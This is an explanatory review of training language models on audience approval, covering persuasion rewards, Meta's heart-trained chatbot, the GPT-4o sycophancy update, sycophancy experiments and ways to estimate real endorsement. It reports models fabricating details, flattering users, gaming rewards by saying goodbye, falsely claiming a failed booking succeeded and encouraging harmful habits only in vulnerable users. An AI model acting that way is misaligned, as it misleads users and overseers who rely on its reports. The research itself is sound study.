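Qwen's social media posts had the largest gain in audience and the largest rise in unsupported claims. They won 57.5% of comparisons, and the number flagged for such claims rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In one post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, the trained model gave the death toll as 80, although the article said at least 78. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention a material.

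The trade-off was common but not universal. The flagged share rose in 18 of 20 cases across both models, both training methods and all five kinds of harm, which also included populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of dangerous behaviour in social media posts. However, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less likely to contain unsupported numbers.

Some of the abstract's percentages make small differences look large. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is about three extra messages in 1,024. The abstract also combines results from different experiments. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from the simpler training method, while the 14% rise in deception comes from training with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same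 model and method.

### What the checks counted as harm

The "disinformation" check looked only for numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the source, so it would flag a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere but miss an invented quotation. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which may be unwelcome but aren't false. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 20 messages for each check. The labels matched on 18 of the 20 for four of the checks and on 16 for encouragement of dangerous behaviour. That is reasonable agreement, but 20 messages are too few to measure a small rate of false alarms, which matters when only 1–3% of sales pitches are flagged.

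As with KARMA, a further control would help. The researchers compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Training a model on its own writing might make it less careful even if no audience had picked the examples.

### How far to trust a simulated audience

The simulated buyers saw two sales pitches but not the original product description, so an invented detail could make a pitch more attractive without anyone discovering that it was false. Real buyers can look up a product, return it or leave an angry review, and readers may already know the facts of a news story. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication like this. Their experiment is closer to a market in which people react once, quickly, and never find out whether they were misled, as is often the case when people like a post on social media.

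The audience was also odd, as some of its members were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but the harms were less consistent. Averaged over both models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. Unsupported numbers didn't rise in campaign statements, and in social media posts they rose by 9%, compared with 71% for the first audience. Encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell by about 6%.

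The simulation did predict one human reaction well. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. The researchers treated the 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them and each pair appeared many times, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. They also didn't check whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular, or what those people would have thought after learning the truth, which matters because a choice based on a false claim is a poor sign of endorsement.

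### Rewarding persuasion without rewarding deception

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found a similar result in a more direct test of persuasion. When the reward depended only on how far a message changed someone's beliefs, training substantially increased misaligned behaviour. The paper attributes this to the reward favouring whatever strategies shift beliefs most, whether or not they are honest. Some of the fabricated claims were deceptive, while others were hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces by mistake.

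According to the same paper, telling the model which strategies to use, starting from a stronger model and including good conduct in the reward could together make messages more honest and more persuasive, even for smaller models. If so, the link between winning an audience and misleading it comes partly from a badly designed reward.

A reward could include honesty by penalizing invented details. Suppose that an invented detail raises a sales pitch's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and that an automatic checker catches 80% of invented details. If a win is worth 1 point, inventing a detail gains the model 0.06 points on average, so the penalty for each detail caught has to exceed 0.075 points (0.06 ÷ 0.8) to make inventing one a net loss on average. If the checker catches only 20%, the penalty has to exceed 0.3 points. But these catch rates are averages over all invented details, so the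 model can still gain from any kind of false claim that the checker reliably misses, and with enough training it is likely to find one.

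## Reactions and return visits of chatbot users as rewards

A company with a popular chatbot can use its own users' behavior as a reward instead of Reddit votes or a simulated audience. It can record approval metrics, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and hearts, and a propagation metric, which is whether users come back the next day.

### How Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and they do so on about 0.1% of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts as a reward in training and tested the resulting models on real users.

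The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts seemed to predict which new users would stay. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of messages sent. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, while the same increase in the thumbs-down rate was associated with 7% lower odds.

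Ten percentage points, though, is about a hundred times the average rate of heart reactions. The largest increase the team later achieved was about 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. People who already liked the chatbot were probably more likely both to stay and to leave hearts, in which case getting other people to leave hearts wouldn't keep them.

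The training went as follows:

1. The team collected a million replies along with the conversations leading up to them. They included enough hearts to make up 10% of the examples.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart.
3. The chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote four replies to each prompt. Training moved it towards the one with the highest predicted probability, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.
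4. Two other reward models did the same for helpfulness and safety, using their own sets of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

The heart model predicted hearts well. About 85% of the time, it scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. But Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the correlation might not hold for a model trained to raise the score.

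The team then gave each of the three new versions at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

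The 28% gain is fairly secure, but the 9.7% gain is not. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to almost 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages refer to a reward model's score, not users' ratings, and they are hard to interpret because only differences between scores have a meaning in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the scores are on the usual scale, the loss was modest. A fall of 0.25 points means that the raters the reward model imitates would prefer the original chatbot's typical answer about 56% of the time, and a fall of 0.07 points means they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

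### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart when a chat ends well. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, so the chatbot began to say goodbye at odd moments. In one example, it answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

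Users may end a chat and leave a heart because they are satisfied, but getting them to end the chat sooner doesn't make them satisfied. This is an example of causal Goodhart, in which optimizing a signal fails to achieve a goal because the signal is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it.

The form of the data made this mistake more likely. A heart belongs to one reply, and nobody knows whether the same user would have left one on a different reply. If someone writes "thanks, that's everything", almost any friendly answer might get a heart. The team checked whether reward models can learn from such unpaired labels. They took a public dataset in which people had compared two answers to the same prompt, dropped one answer from each pair and trained on the rest. Accuracy fell by only 3%. But these labels still came from side-by-side comparisons, so a prompt that put people in a good mood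 couldn't produce extra positive labels, as can happen with hearts.

The farewells account for little of the gain in hearts. The version with the highest weight said "bye" about 20,800 more times per million replies than the original. If each of those replies was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they added about 21 hearts, out of a total gain of about 280. Banning "bye" would therefore remove the most obvious change but leave most of the effect in place. Most of the remaining gain probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Accuracy is unlikely to have contributed much, because the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

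The team saw reward hacking only at the higher weight, although the use of "bye" had already nearly tripled at the lower one. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. This minimum standard would stop charm from making up for a lack of helpfulness, as it can in a weighted sum.

Han and colleagues chose hearts as a reward partly because hearts predicted that users would return, but the trained chatbot was more likely to end conversations. They acknowledge that this could harm long-term engagement. Their live test results cover hearts but not return visits, so it is unclear whether hearts still predicted return visits after the training.

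### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The post gives no figures for how much the thumbs reward contributed.

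A small change in the weight given to the thumbs reward can change which answer training favours. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 0.2 points below an honest one on the main reward but 0.5 points above it on the thumbs reward. With a weight of 0.3 on thumbs, the honest answer's total reward is 0.05 points higher. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer's total is 0.05 points higher, and training would push the model towards flattery on every question of this kind.

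OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

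OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Whether this would fix the problem depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction, and the obvious measure is whether people come back.

### Return visits and the version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. A version staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

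A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

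OpenAI used thumbs clicks as a reward during training, and return visits to help choose which trained version to release. Choosing the best of several versions this way also optimises for return visits, though more weakly than thousands of training steps would.

The HH episode complicates the idea that approval is a healthier measure than spread. Approval clicks and return visits supported the same conclusion, but the staff who had thought most carefully about the model's behaviour reached a different one. Flattery could explain this if it is pleasant in the moment and also gives people a reason to come back. In that case, return visits offer false reassurance about the clicks, because both measures share the same error.

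Suppose that two standardised scores each have a correlation of r with endorsement and a correlation of ρ with each other. Their average has a correlation with endorsement of

r × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

If two unrelated scores each have a correlation of 0.3 with what the developer wants to measure, their average has a correlation of 0.42 with it. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, that figure is only 0.32. If two unrelated scores each have a correlation of −0.2 with what the developer wants to measure, their average has a correlation of −0.28, so a developer who adds a second score as a precaution can end up with a worse guide than either score alone.

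OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's use of return visits, telling the reporters that they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable argument for much of what people do with a chatbot, since few would keep using one that broke their code. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may simply use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Either way, a company can't treat a rise in visits as evidence that users are better off.

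It is also unclear whether users rejected HH on reflection. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and those in the A/B test had liked HH. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Neither the complaints nor the visits came from a representative sample of users asked for their considered opinion.

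### How people rate flattering answers

Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from those of other changes in a new model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them talked to a chatbot set up to endorse what they had done, and the rest talked to one set up to disapprove.

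Across the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, including the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return. Yet those who had the sycophantic chat became more convinced they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When people wrote a message to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic ones.

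These results show that users can approve of a chatbot more and be more willing to return to it while its advice gets worse, if one accepts that people should sometimes apologise. Two of the experiments used scenarios from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which gave some outside standard for judging the advice. In the live chats, nobody could know who was right. The experiments also lacked a neutral version for comparison, because when the researchers tried one, people often took its answers as agreement. Part of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery.

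In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people talked to an ordinary chatbot, an "objective" one or one of two sycophantic ones. The objective version got the lowest ratings, averaging 3.76 for satisfaction against 4.41 for the ordinary one. But the ordinary version also scored higher on satisfaction and trust than the most sycophantic one. A developer who followed these ratings would avoid bluntness but would not necessarily end up with extreme flattery. Conversation length would not have helped detect the differences in ratings, because people averaged 3.3 to 3.6 exchanges with every version.

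People who could compare chatbot styles still tended to choose the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging one more often called its advice objective.

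Many people may know they are choosing comfort over advice, and some have good reason to. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who credit ChatGPT's validation with improving their mental health, and others who stopped trusting its opinion of their work. A developer can't tell from a click whether a person wanted comfort or advice. If someone asks for feedback on a business plan and gives a thumbs-up to empty praise, the click records that they enjoyed the praise.

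### Ratings before and after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a similar problem in real conversations with Claude. They defined three ways a chat could disempower someone: giving them false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their values. A Claude model rated how severe these risks were in each conversation. Severe risks were rare. The most common was of false beliefs, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic.

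The researchers then rated more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average, for all three kinds of risk.

When there were signs that a person had adopted Claude's moral judgement or acted on its advice about a decision, the share of thumbs-up clicks fell well below average. Some users had sent a romantic interest or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs continued to give above-average ratings.

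This is some of the most direct evidence that approval in the moment can differ from later judgement, but it is partly circular. The signs that a person had acted often included expressions of regret, so the method was more likely to pick out people who were unhappy with the result. It could more easily miss someone who sent Claude's message and got a second date. The study also compares different conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The pattern held within each subject area, so more generous ratings for relationship advice than for computer code don't fully explain it.

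Waiting before asking users for a rating helps if they find out what went wrong, but false beliefs are a harder problem. Someone who still believes in an imaginary conspiracy will approve of the conversation that confirmed it, probably even on reflection.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into giving them, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the best with a standard Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model therefore lacked the clear bias that the thumbs data would suggest, but it did not correct the problem either. The model that graded the answers for disempowerment was inconsistent, so the test could have missed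 a small effect.

### Learning which users reward manipulation

A model can get good average ratings while treating a few people very badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers trained the model on the most strongly rated conversations.

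In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist to support harmful habits, and it learned to encourage those habits.

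At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward it, while the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and kept giving the others sensible answers. It could tell the two groups apart using the background information in each conversation. The effect persisted even when that information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

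A small minority is enough because of how the reward is calculated. Suppose each user gives a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers that suit them and 50% of those that don't.

| What the model does | Average thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 89.2% |
| Manipulates everyone | 50.8% |
| Manipulates only the 2% who reward it | 90.0% |

Targeting the 2% gives the highest reward, so thorough enough training will tend to produce this behavior. Yet the average rises by less than one percentage point, which wouldn't alarm anyone looking at an A/B test. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. Safety training and automatic filtering of the training data helped in some settings but not in others.

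Capping each account's influence could limit heavy sharers on social media, but it wouldn't help here, because the vulnerable users don't need to click more often than anyone else. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, who rewarded bad behaviour more reliably than most real people would. Real chatbots also train on many other rewards. The experiment shows that targeting can emerge from ordinary feedback training, but not how often it does. Conversations with a risk of false beliefs received above-average ratings, which suggests that at least some real users would reward a model for telling them what they want to believe.

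### Votes between finished models

Public votes can also influence which model a company releases. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks the models based on these votes. Like the choice of HH, this process selects between finished models rather than training one directly. But a company that wants a high rank can choose the version that wins the most votes, or train on similar votes.

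Voting between side-by-side answers avoids some problems with heart and thumb reactions. Both answers respond to the same question, so a cheerful prompt can't favour one of them. The models also have little information about the voter. But people can still like an answer without benefiting from it, and most won't return a week later to report whether the advice worked. Longer answers with more formatting may also win because they look thorough.

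A site can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that, between equally good models, the longer answer wins 60% of the votes. The correction subtracts log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, from whichever model wrote the longer answer. A model that won 60% of the votes only because its answers were longer would end up level with its rival. But some long answers are better because they contain more useful information, and the correction penalises those too.

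Luck can also distort a ranking if a company privately tests several versions and publishes only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, the highest of their measured scores will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value on average. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means winning ten votes for every one lost. With a standard error of 10 points, the published version would get an undeserved lead of about 15 points, equivalent to winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%. This is a small difference, but it could matter when many models have similar scores.

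Testing ten versions is a sensible way for the company to find a good one when the versions really differ. Collecting fresh votes on the winner would remove the part of its lead that came from luck, but not any part that came from a style voters like.

### The case for user feedback

The usual alternative to users' reactions is the judgement of paid raters, who follow a company's guidelines and are rarely affected by the answer themselves. A rater can judge whether a recipe sounds plausible, but the user may have cooked it. Han and colleagues make this argument for using hearts, saying that a developer who aims to serve users should learn from them rather than from a small group of experts who may want different things.

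A developer that ignores users' ratings has to rely on its own taste instead. Some people want encouragement more than criticism, and an adult who asks for encouragement isn't necessarily making a mistake. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings in their data might partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

Negative feedback may be safer to use than positive feedback. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can read those conversations to find out what, without using the click as a reward. User complaints also made the GPT-4o problem impossible to ignore within about two days of a release that had passed all the automatic tests. Most of those complaints were written criticism, which contains far more information than a click.

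Feedback probably deserves more weight when users can check the answer. Someone who runs a program or follows directions to a station soon learns whether the answer was right, but someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative may never find out, and may click before acting on the answer. A single reward for all conversations gives both clicks the same weight. Heart reactions had a further disadvantage because they were concentrated in emotional and personal chats, where users are least able to check the answer.

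After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It did not say it would stop using thumbs clicks as a reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2026 that human feedback is still central to post-training, alongside synthetic data based on written principles. The two companies' 2026 training summaries don't show how much a thumbs-up influences current models, because a company can train on a user's conversation without rewarding the model for the click.

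## Estimating endorsement from behaviour

Several methods are meant to estimate endorsement more accurately, either by correcting counts such as hearts, upvotes and return visits or by adding a small amount of better data. Most come from research on recommendations and social media, and only some have been used in AI training.

| Method | What it needs | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
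| Weighting reactions by how likely they were | Each person's chance of reacting to each item | Recommendations, search, reward models |
| Inferring hidden value | One trusted signal | Twitter notifications |
| Surveys | Answers from a sample of users | Social media feeds |
| Agreement across divided groups | Ratings from people who usually disagree | Fact-checking notes, including AI-written ones |
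| Written standards as rewards | Rules and a judge to apply them | AI training |

### Correcting for who saw and who reacted

Likes per view describe only the people who saw a post, who may not be typical.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with inverse probability weighting, a method from survey sampling. It needs the recorded ratings and the probability that the system would record each one. The estimated average rating over all N pairs of a person and an item is

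(1/N) × sum of (rating ÷ probability of recording it).

A rating that had a 5% chance of being recorded therefore counts 20 times.

Suppose an algorithm shows a post to half of its author's 200 fans and to 5% of the site's other 800 users. If 90% of the fans and 20% of the others like it, the site gets 90 likes from 100 fans and 8 from 40 others, or 70% of viewers. Dividing each group's likes by the fraction of the group that saw the post gives a weighted total of 90/0.5 + 8/0.05 = 340 likes from 1,000 people. That is 34%, the share who would have liked the post if everyone had seen it.

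The correction makes the estimate less stable. In this example, one extra like from a fan raises the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, and one from anyone else raises it by 2 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N usually makes the estimate more stable but introduces a small bias.

The method assumes that every rating had some chance of being recorded. If the algorithm never shows a post to certain people, weighting cannot recover their opinion of it. The estimate is also unbiased only if the probabilities of recording each rating are correct, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes estimating them as an open problem when exposure is uneven. But rough probabilities can still help. When Schnabel and colleagues deliberately made their probabilities less accurate, the weighted estimates were never less accurate than the unweighted ones.

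They also tested the method on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen themselves. Some of these users had also rated ten randomly chosen songs, which gave a fair test. Weighting reduced the average error in predicting those ratings from 1.15 points to 0.81. For coats in a simulated online shop, the error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. The Yahoo test used a small part of the random ratings to estimate the probabilities, so a platform using this method may need to show some items at random.

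*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applies the same weights to search clicks, which depend heavily on a result's position on the page. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018) found that models corrected for this bias ranked results better than an uncorrected one in offline tests at eBay.

Related corrections now exist for chatbots. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on signals such as clicks, copied answers and skips. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may not have needed a copy, so the data contain no definite negative examples. Their method estimates which explanation is more likely, and also corrects for some answers being more likely than others to get any reaction. They report that the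 reward models were more accurate and that chatbots trained with them performed better. The timing rule in Stanford's Reddit data is a cruder correction that needs no probabilities.

Even a perfect correction of this kind only estimates reactions, so it would still favour flattery.

### Inferring hidden value from one trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to estimate value itself, which they treated as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification that Twitter's algorithm sent to a user. They chose one signal to trust, the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They considered the like button a poor choice because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

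The simplest version of the model assumes that half of all notifications are valuable. Only the other half can get a "See less often" click, so the click rate among them is twice the overall rate. This gives

P(valued | reaction) = 1 − P(See less often | reaction) / (2 × P(See less often)).

If people press the button on 1% of all notifications but on only 0.1% of those they retweet, a retweet indicates value with probability 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95.

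This formula assumes independence, meaning that among notifications a person values equally, those with the reaction and those without it are equally likely to get a "See less often" click. But people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then press the button. If they press it on 3% of the notifications they click on, the formula gives an impossible probability of −0.5.

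This happened with Twitter's data. The table shows the estimated probability that someone valued a notification, given each reaction, under three sets of assumptions.

| Reaction | All reactions independent, given value | Required steps included | Effect of clicking and opening on "See less often" also included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
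| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Quoted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the formula, −1.19 means that people were about 4.4 times as likely as average to press "See less often" on a notification they had clicked. A negative probability is a warning that the assumptions are wrong. The second version takes account of required steps, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. It gives probabilities between 0 and 1 for these reactions, but a click still counts as evidence against value, since 0.32 is below the starting assumption of 0.5. Only the third version gives plausible results throughout the table, though this doesn't prove that its assumptions are right.

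To fit the third version, the researchers also had to assume what share of the notifications in two older sets users valued. They assumed none of those sent at random and half of those chosen by an algorithm. They call this a rough heuristic, since an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise clicks without raising value.

The test covered three days of data from millions of users, but checked only whether the results made sense together. For example, the model learned that a long session in the app was better evidence of value if the notification had brought the person there. Nobody compared the estimates with what users said they valued. The high scores for retweets and quotes give reason to doubt the estimates, because people also share tweets they disapprove of. Someone who enjoys mocking a politician has no reason to ask for fewer of that politician's tweets. The model may therefore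 measure whether people want to see less of something, a much lower standard than endorsement.

For chatbots, *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses a hidden variable more narrowly, to estimate which users vote carefully. It shows people answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Careful users should prefer the stronger model more often, while careless ones may choose at random. Suppose careful users pick the stronger model 80% of the time, careless users choose at random, and the two types are equally common. Someone who picks the stronger model in eight votes out of ten is then about seven times as likely to be careful as careless. A developer can use such estimates to filter preference data before training. But the developer decides in advance which model is better, so a careful user who dislikes the stronger model's style may look careless.

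### Asking a sample of users

Surveys measure endorsement more directly. For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected evidence from public sources and a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform surveys a small sample of users, trains a model to predict their answers, and uses the predictions to help rank other posts.

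The predictions are weak but still useful. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, the selection formula implies that keeping the tenth of posts with the highest predicted answers would raise the average actual answer by about 0.35 standard deviations.

Platforms care whether using these estimates brings people back. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but not every survey did, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of a link. The evidence is better for quality scores, which platforms get from paid raters, classifiers or fixed rules. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook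 removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

These results suggest that a two-week test can favour the wrong version of a feed. They don't show that people endorsed the better-performing version, because retention also measures behaviour. Ranking posts by predicted engagement raises retention too, compared with showing them in chronological order.

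Surveys seem able to produce enough data for a large chatbot, despite the common objection that they produce too little. If a company asked users to rate 1% of replies and a tenth of them answered, it would get 1,000 ratings per million replies, about as many as the hearts Meta's users left. Unlike hearts, these would include negative ratings. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't, so the company might still have to weight the answers.

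Wording survey questions is a harder problem. Platform staff reported that answers differed greatly depending on whether they asked if a post makes you angry or if it would make people angry. Most people answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube offered mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding". People may also give answers that make them look good, and indirect questions only partly avoid this. Even honest answers can favour content the reader agrees with. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference mainly removed attacks on the reader's own side.

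### Agreement across divided groups

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, deals with partisan ratings by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In the formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) published in *Birdwatch*, the predicted rating of note n by rater u is

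μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n, the note intercept, is how helpful the note is. The factors f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The system fits these values to all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. Nobody has to state their politics because, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the viewpoints are whatever characteristics best explain differences in how people vote.

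Only the note intercept counts as the score. Suppose that 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1, that μ + i_u is 0.2 for all of them, and that there is no penalty. Two notes each get 80 helpful ratings out of 100:

| | Helpful, larger side | Helpful, smaller side | Viewpoint factor f_n | Note intercept i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
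| Widely helpful note | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 for X to show it publicly, so only the second note passes. The partisan note would still get 0.3 even if its supporters outnumbered its opponents by 95 to 5, because the viewpoint term accounts for all of the difference between the sides. The real system also penalises intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints, so ratings are attributed to viewpoint where possible.

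Twitter tested this method on random samples of its users. In a survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note. Notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful reduced agreement by 22%. Democrats and Republicans also found the formula's notes more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively. The 41% may be too high, because Twitter used that survey to choose among several algorithms. A later survey, which included notes that scored too low for publication, found a reduction of about 26%. In a live experiment, people who saw notes on tweets were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet them.

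The formula assumes that one line of disagreement matters most. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses a single viewpoint dimension. On any other division, such as one between countries, the larger side could still outvote the smaller. Both sides can also agree on something false. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) used simulated ratings to examine how raters can distort the results.

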